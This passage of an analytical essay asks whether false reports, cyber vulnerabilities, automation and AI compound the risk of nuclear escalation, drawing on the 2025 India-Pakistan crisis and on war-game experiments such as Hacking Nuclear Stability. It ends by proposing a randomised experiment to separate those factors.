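But the order of events weakens Dar's explanation. On the evening of 9 May, before the strike on Nur Khan, Pakistan's spokesman promised that India would "take a hit". If India did intercept a ballistic missile just after midnight, Pakistan's missile attack had also begun before the strike. The strike probably did not cause the retaliation, though it may have made it larger.

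Outside powers mostly helped to calm the crisis. On 8 May, US Vice President J.D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving alarming intelligence, he phoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. McClafferty cites a press report that the intelligence concerned an Indian cruise missile launch and raised fears of nuclear escalation. Justified or not, those fears led the United States to mediate. China and Turkey had supplied some of Pakistan's weapons, but there is no evidence that a third party tried to trick either side into a wider war.

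The conflict therefore offers little evidence of strong compounding. False reports, overloaded radars, drones and several interested powers were all present, yet no published account attributes a decision to escalate to any two of them acting together. Compounding may still have influenced secret discussions, or it may appear only in a longer conflict. McClafferty also warns that each side now thinks it controlled the escalation, which could encourage both to take greater risks next time.

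### Why surviving a few crises proves little

The Stimson Center counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting between nuclear-armed states: the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969, the Kargil War of 1999 and the conflict of 2025. Including the smaller clash of 2019 makes four. Even if each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would have been about a 66 per cent chance that all four ended without it. The absence of nuclear use in these cases is therefore weak evidence of low risk, as is the absence of accidental detonations. Four cases are also far too few to separate the effects of several factors.

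*Evidence of the unthinkable*, a paper on war games about nuclear use, quotes the British official Michael Quinlan's remark that "we have no empirical data beyond 1945" on what happens after someone uses nuclear weapons. This lack of data is the main reason to study war games, because researchers can give many teams the same crisis, vary one detail at random among them and compare what the teams do.

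### A game about hacked nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the most useful of these experiments for the compounding claim. In it, 580 players in 115 teams played the same game at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. About 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

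Schneider and colleagues randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that the neighbour could probably disable their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for an unknown period. Teams in the second learned that they had a cyber weapon that could do the same to the neighbour. Teams in the third had both the vulnerability and the weapon, and those in the fourth had neither. The researchers made the threat more powerful than it would probably be in reality so that a finding of no effect would be more convincing.

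| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Not supplied |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Not supplied |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Both | 38% | 11% | 92% |

No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, which counts against the common fear that a state would rush to use its weapons before an intruder disabled them. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of the players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

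Players' confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than their fear of the vulnerability. It was also stronger, although the researchers had described both the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. The weapon also encouraged other attacks. Twenty-three teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes, and 19 of them combined this with a cyberattack on its NC3.

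A less obvious danger of the vulnerability was that many teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated the launch to make sure that they could still retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. The teams' choices are direct evidence, though only from a game, that doubt about a command system can lead people to automate it.

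### What the four groups reveal about compounding

The game varied the vulnerability and the cyber weapon independently, which allows a rough test of whether their effects compound. In the second scenario, the vulnerability alone added nothing to the rate of nuclear use, and the cyber weapon alone added 21 percentage points. If the effects simply added up, 21 per cent of teams with both would have used nuclear weapons, but 11 per cent did. In the first scenario, the expected rate of nuclear alerts among teams with both, calculated the same way, was 41 per cent, and the actual rate was 38 per cent.

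Neither result is evidence of compounding, and the first suggests that vulnerability may restrain a team that would otherwise attack. But if the groups were about equal in size, 21 and 11 per cent correspond to roughly six teams and three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both conditions also involved cyber operations, so the game did not test whether disinformation compounds with automation or overload.

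The game also had no live opponent, which could hide the most dangerous combination of the two sides' choices. In the second scenario, 92 per cent of teams with both conditions attacked the neighbour's NC3. If the neighbour had ordered its commanders to treat such an attack as grounds for nuclear retaliation, the cyberattack would have started a nuclear war. Each team might think its own choice reasonable without seeing how it combined with the other side's.

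Schneider (2026) has since argued that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. A highly centralised command system is efficient, but it gives an enemy a reason to escalate deliberately by attacking the centre. Entanglement and complexity make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. Decentralising a command system could therefore reduce the risk of deliberate escalation but increase the risk of inadvertent or accidental use, if it also made the network more complex.

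### Games about AI and autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had advanced autonomous systems. Players tried to signal resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. The speed of the machines' reactions then led to escalation the players had not intended.

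The game supports one part of the automation argument, which is that a player who tries to look determined by giving a machine more freedom also has less time to stop it. But it was a single exploratory game with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships and aircraft. It also concerned conventional conflict, and the report recommends running more scenarios.

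CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from early 2023 in which the organisers randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI and machine learning. They found no observable effect on the players' strategies. This counts against the idea that a rival's automation is enough to frighten a government into escalating. However, reading about a rival's AI in a briefing may be less frightening than facing a real system, and a small number of games could miss a modest effect.

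A RAND study for the US Air Force comes closer to the claim that several factors compound the risk. It concludes that individual technologies usually enable failures of deterrence without being their main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen familiar problems. This conclusion is a considered judgement about possible scenarios, and the study does not measure how much risk the combination adds.

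In September 2025, SIPRI brought diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to Stockholm to discuss three scenarios of nuclear escalation involving military AI. SIPRI promised a later publication, but its announcement included no findings. Such discussions can reveal risks that researchers have overlooked and show where people from rival countries disagree. They cannot measure how factors compound the risk unless different groups receive different versions of the same scenario.

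### An experiment that would separate the factors

A direct test would place people in the role of officials who advise a leader during a crisis. They would have ten minutes to decide whether a rival is preparing to attack and to recommend a response. Researchers would randomly vary three conditions:

- Participants receive either 10 reports or the same 10 reports plus 90 irrelevant ones.
- One report about the rival's missiles is either accurate or a forgery that makes an attack look likely.
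- Participants either work alone or receive an assessment from software that has read the same reports, including any forgery.

This produces eight groups. As in the earlier design for testing overload alone, the essential facts and the deadline stay the same, and participants can wait, ask for another report or contact the rival. They should also estimate the probability of an attack. Few teams are likely to choose to use nuclear weapons, but a change in their estimates could show that they are moving towards that choice.

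Suppose 15 per cent of participants recommend escalation when none of the three conditions is present. Overload alone raises the figure by 5 percentage points and a forgery alone by 10, while software alone, reading accurate reports, lowers it by 5. If the effects only add up, 25 per cent will recommend escalation when all three conditions are present. If each pair of conditions adds another 5 points, the figure will be 40 per cent. Only a figure above 40 would suggest that combining all three has an effect beyond those of the pairs.

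The result for software and forgeries would be especially informative because software could make people safer when the data are accurate and more dangerous when the data are false. An experiment that used only accurate reports or only forgeries could not show that the software's effect depends on the accuracy of the data.

The design also tests pairs of factors efficiently. The earlier example needed more than 900 teams to tell 45 per cent from 30 per cent in a test of two factors. The same number of teams, spread across these eight groups, could test all three pairs about equally well, because every team contributes to every comparison. Detecting an equally large effect of all three factors together would take about four times as many teams, or more than 3,600.

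Researchers could reduce this burden by giving each person many short cases. If 250 people each judged 16 cases, they would make 4,000 decisions. These would provide less information than decisions from 4,000 different people, because one person's answers tend to be similar. A smaller group of serving warning officers could then repeat the test. This matters because the West Point cadets were much less likely than members of the public to follow wrong advice from an AI.

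A second stage could add the repeated rounds needed to test for a loop, with two opposing teams that each see only some of the other's actions. To measure how much of any escalation the forgery caused, researchers would need matching games that began with an accurate report. They could also ask teams to explain each decision before learning what the other side had done, because explanations given afterwards may make the outcome seem more deliberate than it was.
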